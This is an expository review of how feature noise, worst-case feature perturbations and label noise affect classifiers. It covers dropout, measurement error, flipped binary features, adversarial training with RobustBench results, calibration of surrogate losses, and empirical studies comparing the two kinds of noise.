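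Wager and colleagues give a related reason why deletion suits text. The logistic version of the penalty multiplies w_j²x_j² by p(1 − p), so a rare word can have a large weight and add little to the penalty if the prediction is confident whenever the word occurs. They simulated 50 useful features, each active in 4% of examples, and 1,000 useless ones that were always active. With 75 training examples, dropout correctly classified 73% of the test examples that had an active useful feature, compared with 66% for a ridge penalty. Over all test examples, the gap was smaller, 55% against 53%, because most had no active useful feature.

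### Noise that is already in the data

All these methods start with the true features and add noise deliberately. A clinic with a faulty sensor has only the noisy readings, so its ordinary training loss already includes the extra term.

If the clinic will go on using the same sensor, it should keep that term, because the training loss estimates the average loss on noisy readings, which is the loss the clinic cares about. *MEBoost* (2017) attributes this argument against correction to Buonaccorsi, and adds that in simple linear regression with a large sample, the uncorrected fit predicts at least as well from noisy features as the corrected one. But in the paper's simulations, correction lowered the prediction error on noisy features too. The large-sample argument doesn't rule this out, because the method also has to select variables from limited data.

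If the clinic will switch to an accurate sensor, the extra term is part of the harm the noise causes. The readings alone are not enough to decide whether to remove it. For example, two clinics could have readings with the same distribution, in which sick patients average (1, 1), healthy patients average (−1, −1), and the recorded features have variances of 1 and 4 within each class.

- In clinic A, the true variances are both 1, and the second sensor adds an error with variance 3.
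- In clinic B, both sensors are accurate, and the second feature really does vary that much.

Any loss computed from the readings alone gives the same classifier in both clinics, but the best rule for future accurate readings has equal weights in clinic A and weights of (1, 0.25) in clinic B.

| Weights | Clinic A, accurate readings | Clinic B, accurate readings |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.25), from ordinary squared loss | 11.3% | 13.2% |
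| (1, 0.57), after adding noise of variance 3 to both features | 8.6% | 15.0% |
| (1, 1) | 7.9% | 18.6% |

Adding still more noise pushes the weights towards equality. This helps clinic A only because equal weights happen to be correct there, and it harms clinic B. Neither the noise nor the penalty it creates provides the missing information about the sensor.

*Measurement error and precision medicine* (2019) describes the same situation in choosing treatments, where a study may have to use error-prone measurements to save money but doctors later have the true values. It treats this as a problem of predicting across domains. Luijken and colleagues report calibration results that fit the idea of an unwanted penalty. They compare the effect of noisier measurements in training to underfitting, and the effect of noisier measurements when the model is used to overfitting.

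When the training data are accurate but the features will be noisy when the classifier is used, the natural remedy is to add noise to the training data, so that the training loss matches the loss in use. Van der Maaten and colleagues give the example of a search engine that drops a feature if computing it takes too long. Engineers can measure how often this happens and delete the feature equally often in training.

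Van der Maaten and colleagues tested this idea on the handwritten digits of MNIST, with some pixels deleted from the test images. With half of the pixels deleted, averaging over deletions in training lowered the error by 40% for the squared loss, 47% for the exponential loss and 60% for the logistic loss. The logistic version also beat FDROP, an earlier method designed for the worst possible deletions, at every deletion rate. The test deletions were random, which suits a method designed for the average case. The researchers also tuned every method on validation images with the same deletion rate as the test images, and a clinic may not know that rate.

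### When all binary features flip together

The second-order formula assumes small errors, but flipping a yes-or-no feature is a large error. Petety and colleagues study features coded as −1 and 1, and begin with noise that has probability p of flipping all of an example's features at once. Their example is a set of sensors wired in series, where one power failure affects them all.

For a linear score without an offset, f(−x) = −f(x). Flipping every feature therefore reverses the margin, exactly as flipping the label would. The average loss is

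(1 − p) ℓ(z) + p ℓ(−z),

which is the formula for symmetric label noise at rate p, so the results for label noise carry over. The squared loss multiplies the best weights by 1 − 2p and leaves every prediction unchanged, which is Petety and colleagues' first theorem. The 0-1 loss is robust too, because it is symmetric. The logistic loss has no such protection, and can fail on data like Long and Servedio's 21-feature example.

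Petety and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the 0-1 loss need not be robust to joint flips. Their counterexample is the population described earlier, where the right rule is "the opposite of x" and 40% feature noise makes "always −1" the best rule for the noisy data. But "always −1" needs an offset, and their theorem for the squared loss applies only to rules without one.

| Loss | Rule learned without an offset | Rule learned with an offset |
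|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | Opposite of x | Always −1 |
| Squared | Opposite of x | Always −1 |

With an offset, the squared loss gives a score of about −0.15x − 0.48, which is negative at both values of x, so the example shows no difference between the losses. The offset breaks the equivalence with label noise because it stays the same when the features flip.

The theorem for the squared loss also assumes unlimited data. On three public datasets, accuracy held up at low noise rates and then dropped. It fell from 94% to 71% at the highest rate tested for predicting the outcome of chess endgames (3,196 examples), and from 97% to 57% for predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes (232 examples). Petety and colleagues attribute the drop to the sample size. This is plausible because the factor 1 − 2p shrinks the signal, as it does for label noise, and the drop was larger on the smaller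 dataset.

### When binary features flip independently

Their second theorem states that if two features flip independently, at different rates below one half, the 0-1 loss is robust for linear rules with an offset under every distribution. In the proof, they consider four ways of labelling the four possible inputs, plot the clean and noisy risks for one set of probabilities and one pair of noise rates, and assert that the result holds for all others.

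It does not hold for all others. If the same two-point population has a second feature that is always 1, and the first feature has a flip rate of 40%, the best rule for the noisy data is still "always −1", which misclassifies a quarter of the clean population. The second feature's flip rate makes no difference because that feature carries no information.

The theorem fails even in one of the four cases in the proof, where the label always equals the second feature, x₂. In one counterexample, the input (1, 1) has a probability of 25%, (1, −1) has 33%, (−1, −1) has 39% and (−1, 1) has 3%. Noise flips x₁ 12% of the time and x₂ 23% of the time.

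| Rule | Error on clean data | Error on noisy data |
|---|---|---|
| Predict x₂ | 0% | 23.0% |
| Predict +1 only if both features are 1 | 3% | 18.5% |

Petety and colleagues say that the score 4x₁ + x₂ − 4, which gives the rule in the bottom row, minimises both risks, but it minimises only the noisy one. Positive examples almost always have x₁ = 1, so a record of (−1, 1) more often comes from a negative example whose x₂ has flipped than from a true positive. Minimising the 0-1 loss misses the clean rule because it correctly fits the noisy records.

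Petety and colleagues also give an example to show that the squared loss is not robust to independent flips. Their conclusion is right, but the example depends on ties. Without noise, two of the three inputs score exactly zero, and they count both as errors, so the noise appears to lower the clean error from 50% to 25%. If a tie counts as half an error, the clean error is 25% with or without noise. Changing the probabilities of those two inputs from 25% each to 26% and 24% removes the ties, and the same flip rates (10% and 20%) then raise the clean error from 24% to 26%. Unequal flip rates shrink the two weights by different amounts, which can change which weight is larger.

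### Neural networks trained on heavily corrupted images

All of these results are for linear scores. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) tested how much feature noise a neural network can tolerate when its labels are correct. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), three collections of small greyscale images with ten classes each. In each of about 54,000 training images, each pixel had probability p of being replaced by a random shade of grey. The corruption stayed fixed throughout training, as it would in data from a faulty camera.

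They then used cross-entropy to train networks with three hidden layers of 128 units, and tested them on clean images. At each noise level they averaged the results over 100 differently corrupted training sets. With 80% of the pixels replaced, a person can hardly recognise anything in the training images, but accuracy was still about 70% or more on all three datasets. Accuracy fell to 10%, the same as random guessing, only when almost every pixel was noise.

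A further experiment on MNIST varied the noise in training and testing separately. The best level of training noise was about the same as the level of test noise, which agrees with the argument that the training loss should match the loss in use. For a given network, though, clean test images always gave the best accuracy. When the level of test noise was unknown, training with about 65% of pixels replaced gave the best accuracy averaged over all levels. The networks saw newly corrupted versions of each image throughout training, as happens when people add noise on purpose. However, a clinic with only one noisy reading per patient can't choose a lower level of training noise.

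To explain why the networks learn anything, Tahmassebpur and colleagues analyse very wide networks trained with squared error. In the limit of infinite width, such a network's output for a test image is a weighted combination of the training labels. The weights depend on a kernel, which measures how similar two images are for the network.

If every pixel is noise, no training image differs systematically from any other. Apart from random fluctuations, the kernel gives the test image the same similarity to all of them, and every class gets the same score. Now let a small share of true pixels, 1 − p, survive. The similarity to each training image changes by an amount proportional to 1 − p and to the overlap between the test image and the clean version of that training image. Adding up these changes over a class gives a score for class i of

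constant + B(1 − p)(N/C) × x·(m_i − m)/d + random error,

where N is the number of training images, C the number of classes, d the number of pixels, m_i the average clean image of class i, and m the average over all classes. B depends on the network and the type of noise but not on the class. The class with the highest score is the one whose average image overlaps most with the test image, so the network acts as a centroid classifier. Its depth and activation function affect only the constants. (The derivation assumes images scaled to mean zero and variance one. For other scalings B can be negative, which reverses the rule.)

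A linear score reaches the same limit through the ridge penalty. With the squared loss and feature noise of variance s², the best weights are (A + s²I)⁻¹m, where A is the matrix of average products of the clean features, I is the identity matrix, and m is now the average of y times the features. As s² grows, A matters less and the weights approach m/s², which is the centroid rule that van Rooyen and colleagues obtained from a strong penalty.

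The formula for the network also predicts how much data the noise costs. The ratio of signal to noise, measured as a ratio of variances, is proportional to

(1 − p)² d N/C.

Halving the share of surviving pixels therefore requires four times as many images per class. The factor (1 − p)² corresponds to the factor (1 − 2r)² in the sample bound for symmetric label noise. Tahmassebpur and colleagues varied the number of images and pixels on MNIST at 97% noise. The log of the measured ratio rose with log(Nd) at a slope of 1.03, where the theory predicts 1.

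They checked the scores directly on networks with 2,048 units per layer and 4,000 training images, under conditions that matched the theory. With three fitted constants, the formula reproduced both the average outputs and the fall in accuracy as the noise rose from about 90% to 100%. Below about 90% noise, the networks' results began to differ from the formula's predictions, so the centroid rule only partly explains the 70% accuracy at 80% noise.

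The rule works well on centred images of digits, clothes and characters, because their class averages are recognisably different. When the averages are misleading, as with the three points that Long and Servedio chose to make the unhinged loss fail, a centroid classifier can get half of the clean data wrong no matter how many examples it has.

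## What changes when features are perturbed in the worst way?

Random errors in the features raise some margins and lower others, but an attacker only lowers them. In the worst-case model, each patient's features can change by any amount up to r, which is now a radius rather than a noise rate, and training minimises the largest loss that such changes can cause. This training problem is called the robust counterpart of the original.

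### The robust counterpart of a linear classifier

For a linear score w·x + b, a change δ in the features changes the margin by y w·δ. The largest possible drop in the margin depends on how we measure the size of δ. The dual norm ‖w‖\* is the largest value of w·δ over all changes of size 1, so a change of size r can lower the margin by at most r‖w‖\*. The table shows three ways of measuring size for a sick patient, with weights (2, 1) and radius r = 1.

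| Limit on the change | Dual norm | Largest fall in the margin | Worst change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature moves by at most 1 | Sum of the absolute weights | 3 | (−1, −1) |
| The straight-line distance is at most 1 | Length of w | 2.24 | (−0.89, −0.45) |
| The absolute changes add up to at most 1 | Largest absolute weight | 2 | (−1, 0) |

The hinge and logistic losses never increase with the margin, so the change that lowers the margin most also raises the loss most. The worst loss is therefore the ordinary loss at a reduced margin:

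ℓ(z − r‖w‖\*).

*Robust Classification* (Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) proves this for both losses. In its version, each patient's features change independently of other patients' features, so the worst total loss is the sum of the worst individual losses. If a sick patient has features (2, 1) and the weights are also (2, 1), her margin is 5. If each feature can move by 1, her margin can fall to 2, which raises her logistic loss from 0.007 to 0.127.

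The robust counterpart is still convex. As a function of the weights, the reduced margin curves only downwards, and a convex loss that falls as the margin rises turns this into a function that curves only upwards. (The squared loss needs a different formula because it also rises for margins above 1, so an attacker can sometimes do more harm by raising the margin. Its worst value is (|1 − z| + r‖w‖\*)².)

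For small r, the logistic loss rises by about

r‖w‖\* (1 − p),

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the recorded label. The factor 1 − p is the steepness of the loss, whereas the effect of random errors depended on its curvature, p(1 − p). The worst-case term is therefore largest for misclassified patients. It also grows in proportion to the size of the errors, while the random term grows with its square, so small errors matter much more when an attacker chooses them. Even the unhinged loss, which random errors with mean zero leave unchanged on average, rises by r‖w‖\* for every patient in the worst case.

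### How the boundary moves

Suppose sick patients average (2, 1) on two features and healthy patients average (−2, −1). The classes are equally common, and within each class the features are independent and have variance 1. When the features are accurate, the best weights are (2, 1). Now suppose an attacker can move each feature by up to 1. Against any rule with positive weights, the attacker lowers both features of every sick patient by 1 and raises both features of every healthy patient by 1, so the averages become (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The second feature no longer separates the classes, so the best weights are (1, 0).

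| Weights | Error on accurate features | Error with random noise of variance 1 in each feature | Error with the worst change of up to 1 in each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1.3% | 5.7% | 18.6% |
| (1, 0) | 2.3% | 7.9% | 15.9% |

Random noise of equal variance in both features doesn't change the best weights, so preparing for the attacker makes the classifier worse under random noise. The best weights also depend on which changes the attacker can make. If the attacker can move each patient by a straight-line distance of up to 1, the best weights are still (2, 1), because the attacker can then move every patient the same distance towards the boundary, whatever the boundary's direction.

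### Regularisation as protection against one shared budget

A support vector machine minimises the total hinge loss plus a penalty on the size of the weights. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, prove that it also solves a robust problem. In this problem, the attacker has a single budget c for the whole training set, so the sizes of all the changes can add up to at most c. If no linear rule separates the two classes, the worst total hinge loss is exactly

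total hinge loss + c‖w‖\*.

The slope of the hinge loss is never steeper than −1, so moving a patient by a distance d adds at most d‖w‖\*, and the whole budget adds at most c‖w‖\*. The attacker can reach this limit by spending everything on one misclassified patient, whose loss is already on the sloping part of the curve. When the classes can't be separated, every rule misclassifies someone, so such a patient always exists. (Support vector machines usually penalise the squared length of w, but Xu and colleagues note that this gives the same solutions once the strength of the penalty is adjusted.)

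The result also holds for other sets of changes, provided the attacker can use the full allowance on any one patient and can otherwise only divide it among several. It does not hold exactly if the classes are separable or if each patient has her own allowance. For example, three patients with margins of 3, 1 and −1 under a rule with ‖w‖\* = 1 have hinge losses of 0, 0 and 2.

- With a shared budget of 1, the attacker can raise the total from 2 to 3, as the formula predicts.
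- If each patient can move by 1, the margins become 2, 0 and −2, and the total rises to 4.
- If the third patient is left out, everyone is classified correctly with a margin of at least 1. Spending a shared budget of 1 on the first patient adds nothing, and spending it on the second adds 1, so the result depends on how close the patients are to the boundary. If both margins were at least 2, the budget would add nothing at all, and c‖w‖\* would be only an upper limit.

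Bertsimas and colleagues call their hinge-loss theorem equivalent to Xu and colleagues' result. But the theorem gives each patient a separate allowance, so the totals can differ, as they do here. With m patients, separate allowances of c can raise the penalty from c‖w‖\* to as much as mc‖w‖\*. Xu and colleagues consider this overly conservative because measurement errors rarely all take their worst possible values at once.

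The result also suggests why regularisation helps when no one tampers with the data. New patients always differ a little from the training patients, so one can think of them as slightly perturbed copies. A clinic with a rough idea of its measurement errors could even use the expected total error as c, instead of following the usual method of trying several penalties on held-out data.

### When only the mean and covariance are known

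A clinic may know how large its sensor errors typically are but not their distribution or any firm limit on them. Shivaswamy, Bhattacharyya and Smola (2006), in *Second Order Cone Programming Approaches for Handling Missing and Uncertain Data*, use only the mean and the covariance matrix Σ of each patient's uncertain features, and take the labels as exact. They require the margin to reach its target with probability at least κ under every distribution that has this mean and covariance. This amounts to using the hinge loss at the reduced margin

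z − γ√(wᵀΣw), with γ = √(κ/(1 − κ)),

where z is the margin at the mean. The same formula results if the features can lie anywhere in an ellipsoid around the mean, whose shape depends on Σ and whose size depends on γ.

Suppose that both weights are 1 and that the two sensors have independent errors with variances of 1 and 3. The square root is then 2. If the clinic doesn't know the distribution of the errors, a probability of 90% requires a γ of 3, and the margin falls by 6. If it knew that the errors were normal, a γ of 1.28 would be enough, and the margin would fall by only 2.6.

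Each patient can have her own covariance matrix, so the method also suits missing values, which the clinic can estimate and treat as especially uncertain. In experiments by Shivaswamy and colleagues, this worked better than filling in the estimates without accounting for their uncertainty. Their method also keeps the usual penalty on the weights. Bertsimas and colleagues object in general to combining this penalty with a margin reduction, because a regularised support vector machine is already robust and reducing the margin further counts the robustness twice.

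### Adversarial training in deep networks

The score of a deep network isn't linear, so no formula gives the lowest margin within a radius of an image. Adversarial training searches for it. For each training image, the algorithm calculates how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has moved by more than the radius. After several such steps, it trains the network on the altered image with the original label. Goodfellow and colleagues used a single step, which would find the exact worst case if the score were linear. The many-step version that Madry and colleagues published in 2017 became the standard approach.

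*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) recounts that Zhang and colleagues later divided the worst-case error into the ordinary error and the share of inputs that are classified correctly but lie close enough to the boundary for an attacker to change the prediction. In the two-feature example, the weights (2, 1) have a worst-case error of 18.6%, made up of 1.3% ordinary error and 17.3% unstable correct predictions. The weights (1, 0) have 2.3% ordinary error and 13.6% unstable correct predictions.

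Zhang and colleagues' loss, TRADES, is the sum of two terms, one for each part. The first is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second is the largest difference between the network's prediction for that image and its prediction for any allowed alteration of it, multiplied by a weight. This second term doesn't use the label. Raising the weight makes the predictions more stable but usually less accurate.

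### Accuracy under attack and under ordinary corruption

Bunzel compared ordinary networks with 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public ranking. RobustBench measures accuracy under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. The table lists the most robust network for each dataset and the maximum change allowed to each pixel, as a fraction of the brightness scale.

| Dataset and limit | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy of the same network on clean images | Best ordinary network on clean images |
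|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The last column exaggerates how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy, because the best ordinary networks often have better designs or more training data. When Bunzel compared networks of the same design, clean accuracy fell by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These figures are as of July 2026, but the newest networks in the ranking date from 2024. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) also describes progress on RobustBench as having plateaued.

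An attack may not find the worst change, so the accuracy measured under it is an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested networks from RobustBench on 1,000 ImageNet images. One network classified 48.4% correctly under an attack of 100 gradient steps, but only 42.4% under AutoAttack.

The ImageNet-C benchmark tests models on ordinary corruptions: noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions. *LAION-C* (2025) found that current models' average accuracy on ImageNet-C stays near or above 60%, and suggests that the benchmark may have become too easy. The same models did much worse on LAION-C's new distortions. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of common edits, such as JPEG compression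 and changes in brightness. The models were generally not robust, and the edits also lowered the accuracy of classifiers built on their outputs. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) found that, among models that process both images and text, those with more parameters are not reliably more robust.

Protection against small attacks doesn't guarantee protection against corruptions such as noise and blur, which can change pixels far more. In an example from Muthukumar and colleagues, noise, motion blur and a change in colour saturation each alter some pixel by 240/255, which is 60 times the usual attack limit for ImageNet, yet a person can still recognise the object. Raising the limit to 240/255 would not help, because it would also allow changes that turn the image into a picture of something else, and a network that kept its original prediction would then be wrong. Muthukumar and colleagues therefore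 propose measuring how far a change moves an image towards training images of other classes. By this measure, a large blur can count as less of a threat than a smaller change that moves the image closer to another class.

A classifier that performs well on average under random corruption can still be vulnerable to attack, because random changes to different pixels mostly cancel out, while an attacker can choose changes that add up. If a linear score has d features with weights of equal size, and each feature moves up or down by r at random, the score typically changes by r times the length of the weight vector. An attacker who chooses the directions can change it √d times as much. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528, so the attacker can change the score about 388 times as much.

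### Which losses are sound?

The robust counterpart of the hinge or logistic loss is convenient, but minimising it might not minimise the worst-case error rate. To study this, theorists often begin with calibration, a condition that considers one input at a time. A surrogate loss is calibrated if, at each input, bringing its expected value close to the minimum also brings the expected target loss close to its minimum. When the model class contains every possible rule, a convex loss is calibrated for the ordinary 0-1 loss if it has a well-defined downward slope at a margin of zero, as the hinge, logistic and squared losses do.

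*Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) proves that no convex loss passes the corresponding test for worst-case error with linear rules. The paper fixes the length of w at 1, so the absolute score is the distance from the boundary. The worst-case 0-1 loss is then 1 whenever the margin is r or less.

The proof looks at inputs for which both labels are equally likely. If the score there is further than r from zero, the attacker can't change the prediction, which is wrong half the time. If the score is within r of zero, the attacker can always make the prediction wrong. A sound loss must therefore be lower, on average over the two labels, when the score is away from zero. But for a convex loss, the average

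½[ℓ(s) + ℓ(−s)]

is a convex function of the score s that is the same for s and −s, so it is always lowest at s = 0. This is the part of the loss that penalised confidence in either direction under label noise. The table gives its value for several losses, with the worst-case 0-1 loss at a radius of 0.1 for comparison.

| Loss | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case 0-1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
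| Logistic | 0.693 | 0.724 | 0.813 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sigmoid, shifted by 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.616 | 0.598 |

The logistic average is lowest where the attacker does the most harm. The hinge average is constant in this range, so minimizing it does not push scores away from the boundary. The sigmoid loss and all other symmetric losses fail for the same reason, because symmetry makes the average constant everywhere. Shifting the sigmoid to the right, to 1/(1 + e^(z − β)) at margin z with β above zero, makes the average fall as the score moves away from zero. Bao and colleagues prove that this shifted loss is calibrated. The ramp loss is also calibrated if its shift lies between 1 − r and 1 + r.

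When w has length 1 and the attacker's limit is a straight-line distance, the robust counterpart is the original loss shifted by r. Shifting a convex loss doesn't help, since it remains convex. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) notes that practical adversarial training uses such robust counterparts, which take the worst value of a convex loss. It extends the negative result for convex losses to some nonlinear models, and *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) extends it to neural networks and to the class of all functions. The second paper also proves that taking the worst value of a convex loss does not restore calibration.

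### Corrections and exceptions

Bao and colleagues later rewrote their paper because the original defined calibration incorrectly. The theorem about convex losses still holds, but the allowed shifts for some other losses changed. They also withdrew the claim that calibration guarantees consistency, where consistency means that minimising the surrogate over the whole distribution also minimises the worst-case error. A linear rule can't choose its score at each input separately, so a loss that is calibrated at each input can still lead to a bad compromise between inputs. Long and Servedio's four-point example shows the same problem for ordinary error.

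The corrected paper adds the result that convex losses can be calibrated if the class probability η(x) stays far enough from one half at every input. The hinge loss needs only some fixed gap, however small, because its average is then lowest at the most extreme score available. The average logistic loss is lowest at a score of log(η/(1 − η)), which must be further from zero than the radius r. This rules out probabilities between 47.5% and 52.5% at a radius of 0.1, and between 38% and 62% at a radius of 0.5.

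Label noise makes this condition harder to meet. If 40% of labels flip at random, the noisy class probability is always between 40% and 60%, even if the true classes don't overlap. The logistic loss is then not calibrated for a radius of 0.5, although it would be with clean labels.

Some distributions cause no problem even without such a gap. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) proves that in certain settings with two normally distributed classes, minimising the worst-case version of any strictly decreasing loss gives the weights with the lowest worst-case error. In the two-feature example, which is a simple case, all weights of a given length produce margins with the same spread. The loss is therefore lowest for the weights with the highest average margin after the attack, and these also have the lowest worst-case error. So the logistic loss leads to the weights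 (1, 0), as the 0-1 loss does.

The experiments don't show a clear advantage for calibrated losses. Bao and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell the digit 0 from each of the other digits in MNIST, using losses shifted by 0.5, and measured the error under the worst feature changes within a radius of 0.1.

| Digits | Ramp | Sigmoid | Hinge | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 3.4% | 1.7% | 8.7% | 32.1% |
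| 0 and 4 | 6.9% | 9.3% | 7.2% | 26.9% |
| 0 and 5 | 23.3% | 34.0% | 23.3% | 26.9% |
| 0 and 7 | 6.7% | 7.3% | 9.0% | 30.2% |

The hinge loss, which isn't calibrated, beat the calibrated sigmoid loss on seven of the nine pairs. The ramp loss did best overall, but it wasn't calibrated either, because its shift was 0.5 and the corrected theorem requires a shift between 0.9 and 1.1 at this radius. The logistic loss did badly on most pairs and also failed on artificial data with two equally common, normally distributed classes. On that data, the weights that minimise its expected value are the right ones, so it more likely failed because training stopped before reaching them.

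Convex losses are a reasonable choice for random feature noise, where their curvature acts as a penalty on large weights. Against an attacker, a convex loss can still be minimized reliably, but the result can be the wrong classifier if many inputs have uncertain labels. Ordinary symmetric losses are not calibrated for worst-case error either. Shifting the sigmoid loss makes it calibrated, but its values at z and −z then no longer add up to a constant, so it loses the symmetry that protected it against random label flips.

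## What do experiments that corrupt both features and labels show?

The most direct way to compare the two kinds of noise is to add each to a separate copy of the same data and measure how much accuracy falls. J. Ross Quinlan did this in 1986 with a program for building decision trees, which classify an example through a series of tests on its features. *A study of the effect of different types of noise* (Nettleton, Orriols-Puig and Fornells, 2010) reports that he corrupted the most noise-sensitive feature, then all the features, and then the labels. Wrong labels reduced accuracy more than wrong features did, except when many features were noisy.

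Quinlan also found that at high noise levels, a correct tree did worse on noisy examples than an imperfect tree built from similarly noisy data. Cleaning the features in the training data can therefore reduce accuracy if the features are still noisy when the classifier is used.

In 2004, Xingquan Zhu and Xindong Wu studied both kinds of noise, mainly with Quinlan's later tree program, C4.5. They put feature noise in the training data, the test data or both, and accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the noise increased. According to SCI2S, errors did the most harm in features highly correlated with the class. Removing mislabelled examples could improve accuracy, and so could correcting wrong feature values. When only a feature is wrong, correcting it is better than removing the example, because the example's label and other features are still useful.

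SCI2S cites Zhu and Wu's study as evidence that feature noise is more harmful than label noise, while others cite it as evidence of the opposite.

### Four learners on the same data

Nettleton and colleagues compared C4.5 with naive Bayes, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a linear support vector machine (SVM). Naive Bayes estimates how each feature is distributed within each class and treats the features as independent. Their nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the single most similar training example.

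They used 13 small two-class datasets with four to nine features each. For feature noise at a rate of 50%, they replaced half of each feature's values with random ones from its range. For label noise at the same rate, they flipped half the labels in the larger class and none in the smaller one. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions.

| Noise | Naive Bayes | Decision tree | Nearest neighbour | SVM |
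|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1 | 89.3 | 90.8 | 87.2 |
| 10%, training features | 89.2 | 90.1 | 89.0 | 87.4 |
| 10%, training labels | 86.9 | 89.1 | 86.2 | 86.6 |
| 50%, training features | 88.1 | 86.3 | 82.3 | 84.8 |
| 50%, training labels | 68.2 | 54.0 | 60.5 | 39.4 |
| 50%, test features | 73.7 | 73.7 | 74.3 | 77.3 |
| 50%, training and test features | 77.1 | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.0 |

With 10% training noise of either kind, no learner lost more than five points. At 50%, learners lost between 2 and 9 points from feature noise in training and between 22 and 48 from label noise. The nearest-neighbour classifier lost the most from noisy training features, and the SVM lost the most from wrong labels.

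The label noise lowered accuracy so much largely because all the flips went in one direction. By the earlier threshold formula, predicting the larger class never improves a rule's fit to such labels. The SVM's accuracy of 39% was not far above the 30% or so that always predicting the smaller class would achieve on these datasets. The nearest-neighbour classifier did better because it copies individual labels, and half the labels in the larger class were still correct.

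Label noise improved scores on one dataset, which had 576 examples in one class and 49 in the other. The score was the square root of the product of the accuracies on the two classes. All four learners scored zero with clean labels but between 19% and 43% with 50% label noise, because the flipped labels made the small class look more common.

Results on the same measure complicate Quinlan's advice about cleaning. When half of the test values were noisy, training the decision tree on equally noisy features instead of clean ones raised its accuracy from 73.7% to 75.7%, as he would have expected. But its score on the two-class measure fell from 61% to 47%. The tree made fewer mistakes overall but misclassified more of the smaller class, which would be worse for a clinic if that class were the sick patients.

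Nettleton and colleagues conclude that naive Bayes was the most robust learner and the SVM the least. The SVM ranked low in large part because it neglected small classes, which it also did on clean data. But it lost less accuracy than any other learner when only the test features were noisy. Naive Bayes isn't always robust, either. *When Data Quality Issues Collide* (2025), a study of models that predict which parts of a program contain defects, found that feature noise was the most influential data problem for naive Bayes but only a secondary one for most other models.

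### Random labels and random pixels

In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image networks on CIFAR-10 after giving every photograph a random label. In other versions, they kept the labels but scrambled each image's pixels in a different random order, or replaced the images with random noise. In every version, the networks learned to match all or nearly all of the training examples to their given labels, although there was no general rule to learn.

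The experiment showed that a network can memorise either kind of noise, so a low training error does not mean it has learned anything useful. It did not show which kind lowers accuracy more. Random labels leave no connection between image and class, so accuracy on new images can only match guessing. The outcome can be very different with partial noise, which is the more practical case. Tahmassebpur and colleagues trained networks with 80% of the pixels replaced, and these still classified most clean images correctly.

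### Equal rates are not equal doses

A 20% label-noise rate and a 20% feature-noise rate remove different amounts of information. One way to compare them is to measure how much of the difference between the classes' average features remains in the training data.

If sick and healthy patients are equally common, flipping a share r of all labels multiplies this difference by 1 − 2r, the same factor that shrank the centroid classifier's weights. If the labels are correct, replacing a share p of a feature's values with random values that don't depend on the class multiplies the difference by 1 − p. Flipping 20% of the labels therefore shrinks the difference as much as replacing 40% of the feature values.

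The table extends this calculation to three classes and to DNA, where an error changes one of the four bases (A, C, G and T) to another. It assumes equally common classes and equally likely errors.

| Corruption at rate p | Difference that remains | At 20% | At 50% | Nothing remains at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels flip, two classes | 1 − 2p | 60% | 0% | 50% |
| Labels flip, three classes | 1 − 3p/2 | 70% | 25% | 67% |
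| DNA bases change | 1 − 4p/3 | 73% | 33% | 75% |
| Random values replace features | 1 − p | 80% | 50% | 100% |

Random replacement also changes fewer values than its stated rate because, as SCI2S points out, it sometimes picks the original value again. If a researcher replaces 20% of a yes-or-no feature's values with coin tosses, only about 10% of all the feature's values change.

On the other hand, feature noise usually affects more examples. If a clinic records ten features and each is independently wrong for 20% of patients, only 11% of patients have all ten correct, whereas 80% have a correct label when labels are wrong at the same rate.

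The harm from these errors depends on how many features there are and how much they duplicate one another. Suppose each symptom agrees with the true diagnosis for 80% of patients in each class, and the clinic predicts the diagnosis by majority vote. The table gives the error rate when the records are exact and when 20% of all entries flip independently while the test is in use.

| Recorded features | Exact records | 20% of entries flipped |
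|---|---|---|
| One symptom | 20% | 32% |
| The same symptom, recorded five times | 20% | 23.5% |
| Five symptoms, independent within each class | 5.8% | 19.1% |
| 25 symptoms, independent within each class | 0.04% | 3.0% |

Recording the same symptom five times adds no information when the records are exact, but it protects against most recording errors. Votes based on noisy records of 25 different symptoms are still far more accurate than one exact symptom. The protection from repeated records depends on their errors being independent. If one fault flipped all five copies of a symptom together, the error rate would return to 32%.

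Yang, Wu and Zhu (2004) make a related distinction between useful features that can be predicted from the class and the other features, and those that can't. A clinic can often detect an implausible value in the first kind and sometimes repair it. An error in the second kind is harder to notice, and the rest of the record doesn't contain the information it destroys.

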